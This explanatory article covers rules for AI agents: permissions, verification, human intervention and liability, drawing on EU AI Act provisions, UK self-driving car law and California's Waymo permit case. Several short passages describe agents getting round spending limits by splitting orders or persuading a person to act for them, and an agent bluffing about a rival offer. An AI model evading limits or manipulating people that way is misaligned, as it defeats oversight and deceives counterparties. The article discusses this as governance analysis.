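# Rules for human-AI interaction: when AI systems may act, who checks them, who can stop them and who is liable

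## What are these rules, and whom do they bind?

Rules for human-AI interaction are the laws, official guidance, technical standards, contracts and company policies that determine when an AI system may act, how others can check what it did, when a person may step in, and who is liable for any harm. They matter most for AI agents, which pursue a goal over several steps and use tools, such as a web browser or a payment account, with limited human supervision. A person can ignore bad shopping advice from a chatbot, but an agent may spend the money before anyone checks its decision.

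### The purchasing agent and its parties

Suppose company A has trained a general-purpose model, which can do many kinds of tasks and which other firms can build into their products. Firm B builds a purchasing agent on it and connects the agent to a browser, the firm's supplier accounts and a payment card. Employee C asks for forty office chairs by the end of the month. The agent compares offers and orders the chairs from seller D.

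A is the developer (called the "provider" in EU law). B is the deployer, because it uses the system under its own authority. C is the user, who gives the instructions. D deals with the agent from outside. The agent may also affect people who never interact with it, such as a local furniture maker it left off its shortlist or a colleague whose home address it gave D for delivery. B may appoint an overseer to watch the agent and correct or halt it. In a small firm, the overseer will often be C.

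*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, draws most of these distinctions and notes that the roles can easily overlap. One company can both train a model and run the product built on it. If B retrains A's model on B's own purchasing records, B takes on part of the developer's role. The EU AI Act separates the provider of a model from the provider of a system that uses the model, so B can be a provider and a deployer at once. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that agents widen the gaps in what these parties know. A may not know which accounts B has connected, and B cannot see how A trained the model.

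In an example from the white paper, a user outside Japan asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and the assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, which the user notices too late for a refund. The developer could have trained a more reliable model, the deployer could have required approval before any purchase, the user could have withheld purchasing authority, and the airline could have required a human's consent, so each can blame the others.

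That case is invented, but Gardhouse and colleagues recount a real one in which the AI was the seller. In 2025 Anthropic had its Claude model run an office vending machine. Over a month it sold metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to staff who asked, and lost money. A later version did better in Anthropic's offices but then lost more than $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*, where it gave away a PlayStation and ordered live fish. Models have improved considerably since, so the losses are a poor guide to what an agent would do today. The kind of failure is still instructive because it came from a series of bad trades rather than a single faulty output.

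### Four functions

B now limits the agent to orders of up to €2,000 unless C approves a larger one. This is a permission rule, which states what actions the system may take and on what conditions. Verification means using evidence, such as a log of orders and approvals that C cannot edit, to check that the agent and the people behind it keep to the limit. Intervention is any human act that corrects, overrides, reverses or halts what the agent does, from cancelling one order to cutting off the card. Rules on responsibility set out who bears the loss.

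Suppose the agent orders chairs for €9,000 and C denies having approved them. Without a log, B cannot show whether the agent ignored the limit or C approved the order, and B has little to support a claim for damages against A. Even a perfect log would not help much if nobody had set a limit below €9,000, because the order would not be a breach.

An agent still needs checking when the limit is built into its software. Shavit and colleagues warn that an agent with a hard-coded restriction may get somebody else to take the forbidden step, for example by emailing a person and persuading them. A purchasing agent that cannot pay more than €2,000 at a time might split a larger order into five, and only a person or program that adds up the payments in the log would notice.

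Intervention also depends on verification, because C cannot halt an order that C does not know about. It depends on timing as well. Shavit and colleagues suggest that actions people review only afterwards should be easier to reverse than actions they must approve first. Reviewing an order afterwards therefore suits chairs that D will take back within a fortnight, but not chairs that D makes to measure.

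Holding people responsible for actions they have no power to stop is unfair, and it also fails as an incentive. If B's policy makes C responsible for every order but the agent has no cancel button, C is responsible for orders C could not prevent, and B has less reason to add the button. Shavit and colleagues want at least one person or legal entity to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm, but they don't firmly recommend how to choose that party.

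### The parts of a rule

A method from political science helps to find what a drafter has left out. Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics for her work on how communities manage common resources, studied institutions as the prescriptions that people use to organise their repeated dealings. In 1995 Crawford and Ostrom, in *A Grammar of Institutions*, broke such prescriptions into components. Take this sentence:

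> Firm B must not let its AI purchasing agent place an order above €2,000 without employee C's approval. If it does, B must pay seller D's costs of taking the goods back.

- **Who:** firm B.
- **May, must or must not:** must not.
- **What act:** let its purchasing agent place an order.
- **Under what condition:** the order exceeds €2,000 and C has not approved it.
- **With what consequence:** B pays D's costs.

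The agent cannot owe D anything, so the rule does not begin with "The agent must not", though that would be more natural. AI systems do not currently count as legal actors with rights and duties (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026, *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*), though some scholars propose changing the law to place duties on them directly. Until a legislature does that, the rules bind people and organisations. A sentence with the agent as its subject is a specification for software, and somebody has to add a second sentence naming who must make sure the software meets it.

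In Crawford and Ostrom's scheme, a statement without the consequence is only a norm. A statement that also lacks the "must not" is a shared strategy, such as "above €2,000 the agent checks with C", which describes how people at B do things. *The Grammar of Institutions* (2008), a commentary on the scheme, objects that the line between norms and rules is thin, because one can always assume some "or else" outside mere routine. C surely expects trouble for ignoring the limit, whatever the staff handbook contains. The objection seems right, but for a dispute between B and D the useful test is narrower: whether somebody fixed the consequence in advance, and whether somebody has the authority to impose it.

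The scheme works on real statutes. Basurto, Kingsley and colleagues were the first to code legislation with it, using two American laws. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) applies the same components to AI agents, but its penalties fall on the agents themselves, so that compliance becomes their best option. The framework is theoretical and depends on the penalties changing what the software does, and the penalties would not compensate D for the returned chairs.

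Ostrom also sorted the working rules of any setting into seven kinds, and Morgan, Hashem and colleagues (2023), in *'Team-in-the-loop'*, used them to map how doctors oversee one another and what AI might change. For the purchasing agent the seven would cover:

- which posts exist, such as overseer (position rules);
- who may enter or leave them (boundary);
- what each holder may do (choice);
- how several people's views become one decision (aggregation);
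- who sees which information (information);
- what rewards and penalties follow (payoff);
- which outcomes are open at all (scope).

Morgan and colleagues drew on published literature and did no fieldwork, so their map is rough. It still shows that a rule about "the human in the loop" misses part of how oversight works in a hospital. Team members question each other, and senior doctors have professional reasons to train and supervise juniors that they may not have for supervising software. Similarly, the accounts clerk at firm B who queries an odd invoice is part of the oversight even if no AI policy mentions her.

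### Who can enforce which kind of rule

The €2,000 limit could appear in several kinds of document, and its force depends on which.

| Instrument | Who writes it | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | A legislature | Regulators and courts; sometimes the injured person, by suing |
| Regulator's guidance | The authority that applies a statute | Nobody directly; the authority enforces the statute behind it |
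| Technical standard | A standards body | Nobody, unless a statute or contract makes it count; a certifier can withdraw a certificate |
| Contract | The parties | The parties, before a court or arbitrator |
| Company policy | The company | The company, by disciplining staff or closing accounts |

The EU AI Act is binding law. It entered into force in August 2024, but not all of it applies yet. Most of its duties concern high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed those duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended use, and an office purchasing agent is not necessarily high-risk. National market surveillance authorities share enforcement with the EU's AI Office, and Gardhouse and colleagues expect agents to make it harder to tell which of them is in charge. A voluntary code of practice explains how providers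 of general-purpose models can meet their duties, which are binding. The AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology is also voluntary, as is the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 on managing AI within an organisation, unless a customer writes it into a contract.

Company policies influence an agent's behaviour the most, because developers train models on them. Anthropic calls its document a "constitution" and OpenAI calls its own a "model spec". Kolt and colleagues criticise the process by which companies choose the principles in these documents as often opaque and open to little public scrutiny. D ordinarily cannot enforce these policies, and A can rewrite them.

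The same sentence can therefore bind different people, or nobody, depending on which document it appears in. The €2,000 limit binds C as an employee if it is in B's staff handbook, and D can rely on it if it is in a supply contract. If it appears only in the agent's standing instructions, it may work perfectly well without binding anyone. The furniture maker whom the agent passed over is not a party to any of these documents, so any claim she has must come from the general law.

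### How much the agent does alone

A permission rule must also specify when a person gets involved. Engineers were drawing up scales for this long before language models existed. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) describes ten levels for remotely operated underwater vehicles, from a person doing everything to a computer doing everything. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) uses five, each named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Four levels are enough for the purchasing agent.

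| Step | What the agent does | Level in Sheridan and Verplank | Nearest role in Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests | Shows C three chairs; C places the order | 2 to 4 | Operator |
| Acts after approval | Fills the basket and waits for C to confirm | 5 | Approver |
| Acts unless stopped | Announces the order and places it in an hour unless C objects | 6 | None |
| Acts and reports afterwards | Places the order and sends C the receipt | 7 | Observer |

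The two scales match only roughly. The 1978 levels describe a single decision, while Feng and colleagues describe a whole task, and their collaborator and consultant roles concern who does the planning. One agent can also operate at several levels at once, for example by buying paper without asking but waiting for C before it buys chairs.

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design choice, separate from capability. A simple agent that runs calculations unattended all day has more autonomy than a very capable one that must ask before each action. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) also separates autonomy from permission. For example, B may allow the agent to take part in large purchases but forbid it to complete one alone. The paper's top level covers an agent that delegates part of its authority to subordinate agents, as the purchasing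 agent would if it used another agent to arrange freight.

These scales have begun to shape governance proposals. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the five user roles and calls for stricter controls at the higher levels. Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates", in which an outside body would state the highest level at which an agent may run with a given set of tools in a given setting. Adding a new tool could invalidate the certificate. They also see levels as a limited guide to risk, because two agents that differ only by a single click of approval pose much the same risks.

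### From ethics guidelines to declarations

The four functions took shape over several years. In April 2019, a group of experts convened by the European Commission published *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, after more than 500 comments on a draft. One of its seven requirements is human oversight, with a person "in the loop", "on the loop" or "in command". Another is accountability, which includes systems that auditors can examine and redress for people whom the systems harm. These two requirements cover intervention, verification and responsibility in outline. The guidelines barely cover permission, perhaps because few systems in 2019 did much on their own. They were voluntary, and a self-assessment checklist followed in 2020.

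OpenAI's 2023 white paper addressed agents directly and offered seven practices: test whether the agent suits the task, restrict its actions and require approval for some, set cautious defaults, make its activity readable, monitor it automatically, make its actions traceable to somebody, and keep the ability to interrupt it. It gave permission more prominence than earlier guidance had. These practices were also suggestions, and each came with a list of open questions, such as how to keep approval from becoming a formality.

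By 2026 such ideas had reached political campaigns. The best known of the new codes is *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which campaigners drafted in New Orleans in January and published on 4 March. The press release, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), lists faith groups, conservative media figures, labour unions and progressive organisations among the declaration's backers. By 5 December 2026, 313 organisations and 908 individuals had signed it, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the political strategist Steve Bannon.

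It touches all four functions, unevenly:

- **Permission:** "Humans should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems." The outright bans concern extreme cases, such as systems that replicate themselves or control weapons of mass destruction.
- **Verification:** Highly autonomous systems need independent review before development if it is not obvious that people can control them, and chatbots need safety tests before release. Neither clause plainly reaches an office purchasing agent.
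- **Intervention:** People should have the authority and the capacity to override AI systems, and powerful systems need an off-switch for their human operators. Whether that operator is A, B or C remains open.
- **Responsibility:** Developers and deployers are to be liable for defects, misrepresented capabilities and inadequate safety controls. There is no formula for dividing a loss between A and B, and the clause leaves out the user.

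Most of these clauses would fail the five-part test. The off-switch clause names "powerful AI systems" in the first part, where a rule needs a developer or a deployer, and it sets no consequence for a breach. The main exception is a demand for criminal penalties against executives in the gravest cases, which only a legislature could grant. The declaration binds nobody, and signatories to the version published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, agree only "with the spirit" of the principles.

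Its website reports a March 2026 poll of 1,004 likely US voters, 72% of whom wanted AI companies to be legally responsible for harms. This is evidence that voters support the principle, but a respondent could agree with it without having a view on whether A or B should pay for the chairs.

A second code, the *Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace* (2026), is narrower and closer in form to a rule. Under it, no organisation should start, and no government should permit, fully automated self-improvement of AI systems without the means to monitor and, if necessary, halt them. This provision specifies who must refrain, from what and under which condition, but not what happens if they violate it. For military AI, the signatories ask states to adopt a binding treaty prohibiting the reckless integration of AI into the control of nuclear weapons.

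## What does a complete set of rules look like? The case of self-driving cars

The declarations of 2026 mostly leave open who must act and what happens if they don't. British law on self-driving cars specifies both. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* covers which vehicles may drive themselves and where, what their makers must report, when a person has to take over, and which company is responsible for the driving. The *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* determines who pays the victims of a crash.

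Much of this is law on paper only. The official text of the 2024 Act, current to 12 June 2026, gives this picture:

| Part of the scheme | Status |
|---|---|
| Safety test, authorisation, company duties, fines, suspension | Not in force |
| Driver's immunity | Not in force |
| Crash inspectors | Not in force |
| Offence of tampering with a vehicle's driving software | In force since 1 January 2026 |
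| Permits for automated passenger services | In force since 15 May 2026, but without the fines for breaching them |
| Insurer pays first (2018 Act) | In force since 21 April 2021, for vehicles on a government list |

Until ministers bring the rest into force, no car can be authorised, and the person behind the wheel is an ordinary driver under criminal law.

### From the safety test to a named company

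A vehicle passes the "self-driving test" if its designers intended one of its features to let it travel autonomously and it can do so safely and legally. A vehicle travels autonomously when equipment controls it and no person is monitoring it or its surroundings so that they can intervene immediately. A car therefore fails if its driver must keep watching the road, however well the car steers, and a company cannot rely on an alert driver to make up for weak software.

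"Safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law. The Act sets no number for either, but requires the government to write a statement of safety principles intended to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and the roads safer overall. This benchmark is stricter than the average driver, who is sometimes tired or on the phone. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the first statement before the government can authorise any vehicle.

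A car can pass the test for dry motorways but fail it for city streets. Each authorisation therefore lists where and in what circumstances the feature may run, how it switches on and off, and whether it needs a "user-in-charge", a person who is not driving but is ready to take control. This is a permission rule like firm B's €2,000 limit, with the conditions in writing.

Every authorised vehicle must also have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company with general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to meet the test. The company must have a good reputation, enough money and the competence to do the job. The government lists each authorisation in a public register with the company's name, and the authorisation takes effect only once it is listed. For journeys with no user-in-charge, the government can license a second company to detect and respond to problems during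 the journey. The first company's role is closest to developer A's and the second's to deployer B's, although one company could hold both roles.

### Monitoring the cars and withdrawing permission

The government must monitor how authorised vehicles perform and publish its conclusions every year. It can order a company to hand over information or make staff available for questioning. Giving false safety information, or failing to provide safety information when required, is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. The maximum rises to 14 years if the missing information would have revealed a heightened risk of the kind of incident that then killed or seriously injured someone. The person a company nominates to answer for its information is also guilty, unless they can prove they took all reasonable precautions.

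A vehicle commits a "traffic infraction" if it does anything that would be an offence, or would incur a penalty charge, with a person in control. The Act assumes that nothing can be proved about that hypothetical driver's state of mind, so the government does not have to argue about what the software intended. After an infraction, the government can order the company to prevent a repeat, compensate other road users or pay a fine.

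Separate inspectors would investigate crashes to find the causes without assigning blame, much as air accident investigators do. People may speak more freely to an investigator who is not building a case against them. However, an inspector's report may still include findings that let readers infer who was at fault.

The government can suspend or withdraw an authorisation without the company's agreement if the vehicle has committed an infraction, no longer passes the test or has breached a condition. It can also suspend an authorisation while it investigates whether a suspected problem of this kind exists. Normally it must hear the company first, but in an urgent case it can suspend immediately and hear the company afterwards. The company can appeal to a tribunal. A driver who could not reasonably have known about the suspension keeps the immunity described below.

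### The takeover demand and the driver's immunity

A "transition demand" is a signal from the car that the user-in-charge must take control by the end of a set period. The UK Parliament did not fix the period in seconds, but the government must set requirements designed to give the person enough time to prepare and take over. The requirements must also be designed to make the signal perceptible to anyone who may legally be the user-in-charge, including disabled people. The car must keep driving safely and legally during the period, give another alert when it ends, and respond safely if the person still has not taken control.

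While the feature is on, the user-in-charge commits no offence arising from the way the car drives. She still has a driver's other duties, so she must be sober and hold a licence. The immunity has four exceptions:

- the transition period has ended;
- she has left the car somewhere it may not stop or park;
- the car has used a road without paying the toll or charge;
- she has deliberately interfered with the equipment, or knows that someone else has, so that the feature runs outside its authorised conditions.

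### One crash, minute by minute

Suppose all of this is in force and a woman is travelling to work in an authorised car. Its takeover period is one minute, a figure I made up for this example.

| Time | What happens | Who answers |
|---|---|---|
| 08:00 | She switches on the motorway feature | She does, if she is drunk or the car is obviously too dangerous to use |
| 08:20 | The car breaks a speed limit | The company, to the government; she is immune |
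| 08:31 | The car approaches roadworks it cannot handle and demands that she take over; she is asleep | Still the company, for the next minute |
| 08:32 | The minute ends and the car gives a second alert | She does, for driving offences from now on; the company, for how the car copes without her |
| 08:33 | The car stops in its lane and a van hits it | She or the company, depending on how the car stopped |

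If the car slowed gradually with its hazard lights on, as its authorisation required, prosecutors can charge her as the driver. They still have to prove an offence such as careless driving, and the court judges her by what she did, which was to sleep through two alerts. If the car braked hard without warning, it broke the requirement to deal safely with an unresponsive person, and she regains her immunity for any offence that results from that failure.

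The driver must prove that she was the user-in-charge and that the minute had not run out. If she blames the way the car stopped, she needs only enough evidence to raise the issue, and prosecutors must then disprove her claim beyond reasonable doubt. Most of that evidence will be in the car's log. The Act's clauses on sharing data mention public authorities and businesses such as insurers, but not the driver.

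If the collision had happened at 08:31, she would have committed no driving offence. The company could face a fine or suspension, but it could face a criminal charge under the Act only if it had also withheld or falsified information. The argument for this rule is that people should risk prison for concealment, which a manager can choose to avoid, and not for every error in the software. Some readers will still find that too lenient for a fatal crash.

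The injured van driver doesn't have to wait for any of this. He claims from the car's insurer, which is liable if the car caused the accident, even partly, while driving itself. The law firm Hogan Lovells says this is meant to spare victims a long and costly case against the manufacturer. It writes that the claimant must prove only that the vehicle was "at fault", but the statute uses the word "caused", which seems easier to prove.

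Once the 2024 Act's amendments take effect, a car will count as driving itself for as long as an authorised feature is on. The end of the takeover period would then not affect the van driver's claim. If the feature had switched itself off at 08:32, he would need to show that the woman was negligent, which should not be hard because she was asleep.

She can also claim for her own injuries, though the insurer may reduce the payment for her share of the blame. The insurer owes her nothing if the accident was wholly due to her negligence in letting the car start driving itself at the wrong time, but this exception doesn't cover sleeping through a later demand. The policy may also exclude her claim if the crash resulted directly from a missing safety-critical update that she knew or should have known about. The insurer would still have to pay the van driver, but could then recover the money from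 her as far as the policy allows.

After the insurer has settled the amount, anyone else who would have been liable to the van driver is liable to the insurer instead. That may include the manufacturer, whose share depends on the general law on defective products, covered in a later section. Insurers have lawyers and see many similar crashes, so they are better placed than a single victim to bring such a case. If they cannot prove a defect, they bear the loss and eventually pass it on to car owners through premiums.

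### California's permits and the Waymo restriction

California has regulated driverless traffic on a large scale. According to the California State Assembly, Alphabet's robotaxi company Waymo drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, 32.3 million of them with passengers, and was the only company with a deployment permit.

In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approves where a company may run self-driving cars and which vehicles it may use, while the California Public Utilities Commission reviews the company's plan for passenger safety. In August 2026, the commission approved Waymo's updated plan for a larger service area and a new vehicle, both of which the DMV had already accepted (*Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, California Public Utilities Commission, 2026).

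Companies that test vehicles must also report their mileage and each time a safety driver took control. The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) reports a total of more than nine million test miles in the year to November 2025. Takeovers are a rough measure of safety, since a cautious safety driver will intervene more often than a relaxed one in the same car.

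In 2026 the DMV used its power over Waymo's permit. SFist (2026) reported that Waymo cars drove into active construction zones on 18 May, and that the company paused freeway rides in several cities while it worked on a fix. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that restrictions, corrective measures and a recall of nearly 4,000 robotaxis followed. In November three more Waymo cars entered a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, and another appeared to try to get past a police traffic break.

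The DMV changed Waymo's permit, effective 11 November, to bar its driverless cars from the state's freeways as "an imminent hazard to public safety". The ban stays until Waymo shows it has taken effective corrective action. Potter reported in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets too, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Testing with trained staff on board continued, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026).

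Because the permit specifies where the cars may drive, the DMV could close the freeways to them and leave the city streets open. The case also shows that corrective action may not be enough, since the same kind of failure returned within six months of the first remedy. The DMV went further in 2023, when it suspended the driverless permits of Waymo's rival Cruise after a Cruise robotaxi ran over a pedestrian. It had earlier asked Cruise to halve its fleet, according to InsideEVs. The department's statement, quoted by The Blaze, set no end date for the suspension and still allowed Cruise to test with a safety driver.

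Britain has no comparable record yet. Wayve, a British developer of driving software, launched the country's first autonomous ride-hailing service with Uber in London in September (Wayve, 2026). The cars run under ordinary private-hire licences, which require a human on board. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) found that nobody had used the new permit route.

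Under that route, a taxi-like service needs the consent of the local licensing authority. If the authority does not refuse with written reasons within six weeks, the law treats it as having agreed. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) includes road danger, congestion and accessibility among the criteria for consent. Lightwood (2026), in *Automated passenger services permitting scheme*, promised Parliament that the government would arrange independent assessment, monitoring and enforcement for such services. The fines are not yet in place, so a permit holder that breaks a condition currently faces weaker penalties than the statute suggests.

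### What a general-purpose agent lacks

The British model depends on the task being bounded. Traffic law already defines bad driving, and a regulator can test a car on the roads it will use. A general-purpose agent may order chairs and draft a lease on the same day. No single code covers both jobs, and it is hard to say which "careful and competent" human the agent should be measured against. Firm B can get closer to the model by limiting the agent to approved suppliers, a list of products and a maximum price, much as a self-driving car is limited to authorised locations.

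The takeover demand should be easier to apply to a purchasing agent, because the agent can usually wait for an answer. If employee C doesn't reply, the safe course is normally to place no order. A car at motorway speed cannot simply wait, so the law needs rules for the minute between the demand and the answer.

A **register** is harder to adapt for AI agents. A car has a number plate, and the register would connect its authorisation to one company. Seller D has no such register in which to look up the agent behind an order, and B can start another copy of that agent in seconds. Without a register, a regulator that wanted to suspend a faulty agent would first have to find out who was running it. Errors are also harder to detect. Police officers and construction crews could see Waymo's errors happen, but the furniture maker that B's agent wrongly left off its shortlist may never find out.

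**Compulsory insurance** gives crash victims somebody who can pay. B has no general duty to insure its purchasing agent, and a legislature that wanted to create one would have to decide which losses to cover. The 2018 Act covers death, injury and damage to property. An unwanted €9,000 order or the furniture maker's lost sale is none of these, so applying the same wording to AI agents would leave out much of the harm a purchasing agent is likely to do.

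## Which actions does the law allow an AI system to take?

Under the British scheme, a car may drive itself only where its authorisation allows. Most law on AI instead lets people use a system for anything that no rule forbids or restricts.

| Strictness | Example | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned | Making realistic intimate images of a real person without consent (EU AI Act, Article 5) | In force since 2 December 2026 |
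| Reserved to humans | Refusing health cover as medically unnecessary (Texas) | In force for health plans issued or renewed since 1 January 2026 |
| Allowed on conditions | Screening job applicants (EU AI Act, Article 6 and Annex III) | Conditions apply from 2 December 2027 |
| Allowed with notice | Dealing directly with people (EU AI Act, Article 50) | In force since 2 August 2026 |
| Left free | Ordering office chairs | No AI-specific conditions; general law applies |

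### Bans

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans some practices outright. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces, and scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases. Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025. The ninth covers systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material.

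The ninth ban, in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), treats suppliers and users differently. A company may not supply a system made to produce the banned images, or one that lacks reasonable safeguards and whose design makes such images a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". A company that uses a system breaks the ban only if it sets out to make such images. An advertising agency with a badly protected image generator therefore complies with the ban as long as it uses the generator to make adverts. Developers may still build models that are capable of making such images, as most general image models probably are.

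The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act* highlights two other bans as relevant to agents, on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities. Both apply only if the practice causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. If B's agent invents a rival offer to push down D's price, D may have a complaint under contract law, but the bluff is probably not harmful enough to breach Article 5.

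### A decision reserved to humans

When an American health insurer refuses to pay for treatment as medically unnecessary, the refusal may come from a "utilization review agent", a person or firm that reviews claims. In 2025 the Texas Legislature prohibited these reviewers from having software make such a refusal for them, whether "wholly or partly".

The rule covers only refusals. Software may still approve a claim, and the statute expressly lets reviewers use it for administrative support and fraud detection. Treating refusals more strictly makes sense because a wrong one can leave a patient without treatment, whereas a mistaken approval costs the insurer money.

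The word "partly" is hard to interpret. If a program flags a scan as probably unnecessary and a doctor signs the refusal a minute later, the rule may cover this, because the statute's definition of an automated decision system includes programs that only suggest or recommend a decision. However, *S.B. No. 815*, as proposed by Schwertner and Cook, was stricter and also barred reviewers from using software to suggest, recommend or assist in making a refusal. The legislature dropped those verbs, which suggests that it meant to allow recommendations. On that narrower reading, the wide definition would still have a purpose, because the state's insurance commissioner may inspect any use of such software in these reviews at any time. The narrower reading seems better, but it makes the rule's strength depend on the doctor's willingness to disagree with the program.

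### Notice, and actions left free

Article 50 of the AI Act allows an AI system to deal with people, but the provider must design it so that they learn it is an AI, unless this is obvious. B's agent must therefore say it is an AI when it emails D's sales staff to ask for a discount. If an agent answers D's email, there may be no person to inform, and the duty seems not to apply.

Ordering the chairs is not on any of the Act's lists. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing on the law's timetable, describes the lowest tier of risk as "not regulated". That is not quite accurate, because B must still take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI, although the 2026 amendment makes clear that B need not guarantee any particular level. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Panai, Feliciano and colleagues, 2026) points out that providers of agents also have obligations under EU data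 protection and cybersecurity law. If the agent sends D a colleague's home address, B is answerable under data protection law even though the order itself is unregulated.

### How a use becomes high-risk

The systems that the Act calls high-risk fall between the bans and the free uses. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how to identify them. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard nevertheless expects national authorities to follow the guidelines. The Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*.

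The provider classifies its own system, under the supervision of those authorities. It works through five questions.

1. **Is it an AI system?** The software must infer from its input how to produce an output. A simple script that blocks any order above €2,000 does not.
2. **What is its intended purpose?** This means the use that the provider intends, as its instructions, sales material and technical documents describe it. The provider must settle this before the system goes on the market or into service.
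3. **Is it part of a regulated product?** A system is high-risk if it is a product under certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside assessment. Medical devices are an example. Since the 2026 amendment, a component that serves only convenience or efficiency does not count, unless its failure would endanger health or safety.
4. **Is its purpose on the list in Annex III?** The annex names eight areas, including education, employment and law enforcement. Only the specific uses listed within each area count, and the list is exhaustive until the Commission amends it.
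5. **Does an exemption apply?** A provider can exempt a listed use that poses no significant risk, for instance because the system performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares the ground for a person's assessment. It must document its reasoning and register the system. A system that profiles people can never qualify.

A high-risk system is legal, but its provider must manage risks throughout the system's life, use suitable data, write technical documentation and build in logging and human oversight. The system must also reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Before release, it must go through a conformity assessment, which is a check against the Act's requirements. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and keep its logs. An employer must also tell its workers before it uses such a system on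 them.

### Why the conditions do not apply yet

The original dates were 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2027 for regulated products. In July 2026 the European Union moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 because the technical standards, the guidance and the national authorities that would apply the rules were all late. Lawmakers argued that keeping the first date would have raised compliance costs too much.

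The history of the standards supports the case for the delay. The European Parliament reports that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and that the first harmonised standard, on quality management, appeared only in October 2026. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. Without one, each provider has to work out for itself what an "appropriate" level of accuracy is. But the delay leaves people applying for jobs or loans without the Act's protection for sixteen more months, partly because public bodies did not finish their own work on time.

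If a provider put a system on the market before a cut-off date, the high-risk conditions apply only once its design changes significantly. Later copies of the same model are also exempt until then. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Agents change often, so many will lose the exemption soon, but it still gives providers a reason to leave an old design unchanged when it needs improvement.

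### When the purchasing agent reads job applications

Without changing the software, B now asks its purchasing agent to read the applications for a warehouse job and pick the best five candidates. Annex III lists systems for recruiting or selecting people, including those that filter applications. One listed purpose is enough to make a system high-risk, so the agent becomes a high-risk system even if it mostly buys chairs.

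The system would still be high-risk even if C read every application and made the final choice, because in the European Commission's view human involvement cannot change what a system is for. Human oversight is one of the conditions a high-risk system must meet, and it does not replace the others. Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, advises employers that a tool may be high-risk if it materially influences an employment decision, whoever makes that decision.

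The exemption for narrow tasks would not help B much either. It might cover a program that converts the applications to one format, but an agent that ranks the candidates assesses them as individuals, which is likely to be profiling.

B also cannot avoid the conditions by splitting the work between one module that extracts each candidate's work history and another that scores it. Under the draft guidelines, the two modules count as one system, as do agents that work together through linked actions. B can, however, keep the purchasing agent outside the high-risk rules by running purchasing and hiring as two genuinely separate systems, which is a good reason not to give one agent both jobs.

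B built the agent, so it has a provider's duties as well as a deployer's. It would have both sets of duties even if it had bought the agent from a vendor that sold it only for use in purchasing, because under Article 25 a firm that changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk takes over the provider's role. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) warns that merely using an off-the-shelf generative AI tool for a high-risk purpose can make a firm the provider.

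The vendor would then have to give B its technical documentation, explain known failures and provide access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that customers must not turn its agent into a high-risk system. Such a restriction in the vendor's terms could leave B with all of a provider's duties but much less knowledge of the agent than a provider would normally have. B would still need a written agreement with A, the developer of the underlying model, on the information and access that A will supply.

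Screening applicants is a deliberate step, but B could also move into a listed use by accident. Suppose C asks the agent to find a freelance designer for the new office. Choosing one may be a listed use, because the draft guidelines treat self-employed designers as natural persons and the employment area of Annex III extends to access to self-employment. The same can happen with credit checks. The agent can assess D's finances before it pays a deposit, because D is a company. But if the supplier is a sole trader and the agent looks into her personal finances, it may be evaluating a natural person's creditworthiness, which is also a listed use.

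### Can a law built on intended use cope with agents?

These accidental cases support Gardhouse and colleagues' argument that agents make three assumptions behind the AI Act unreliable: that a system has clear boundaries when a firm deploys it, that its risks stay fairly stable afterwards, and that responsibility can follow distinct roles. A provider of a general-purpose agent cannot easily tell in advance what people will ask it to do. Risk management also has to continue after deployment, because the model's developer cannot foresee every setup. Gardhouse and colleagues worry that systems with serious effects will fall outside the Act's main duties.

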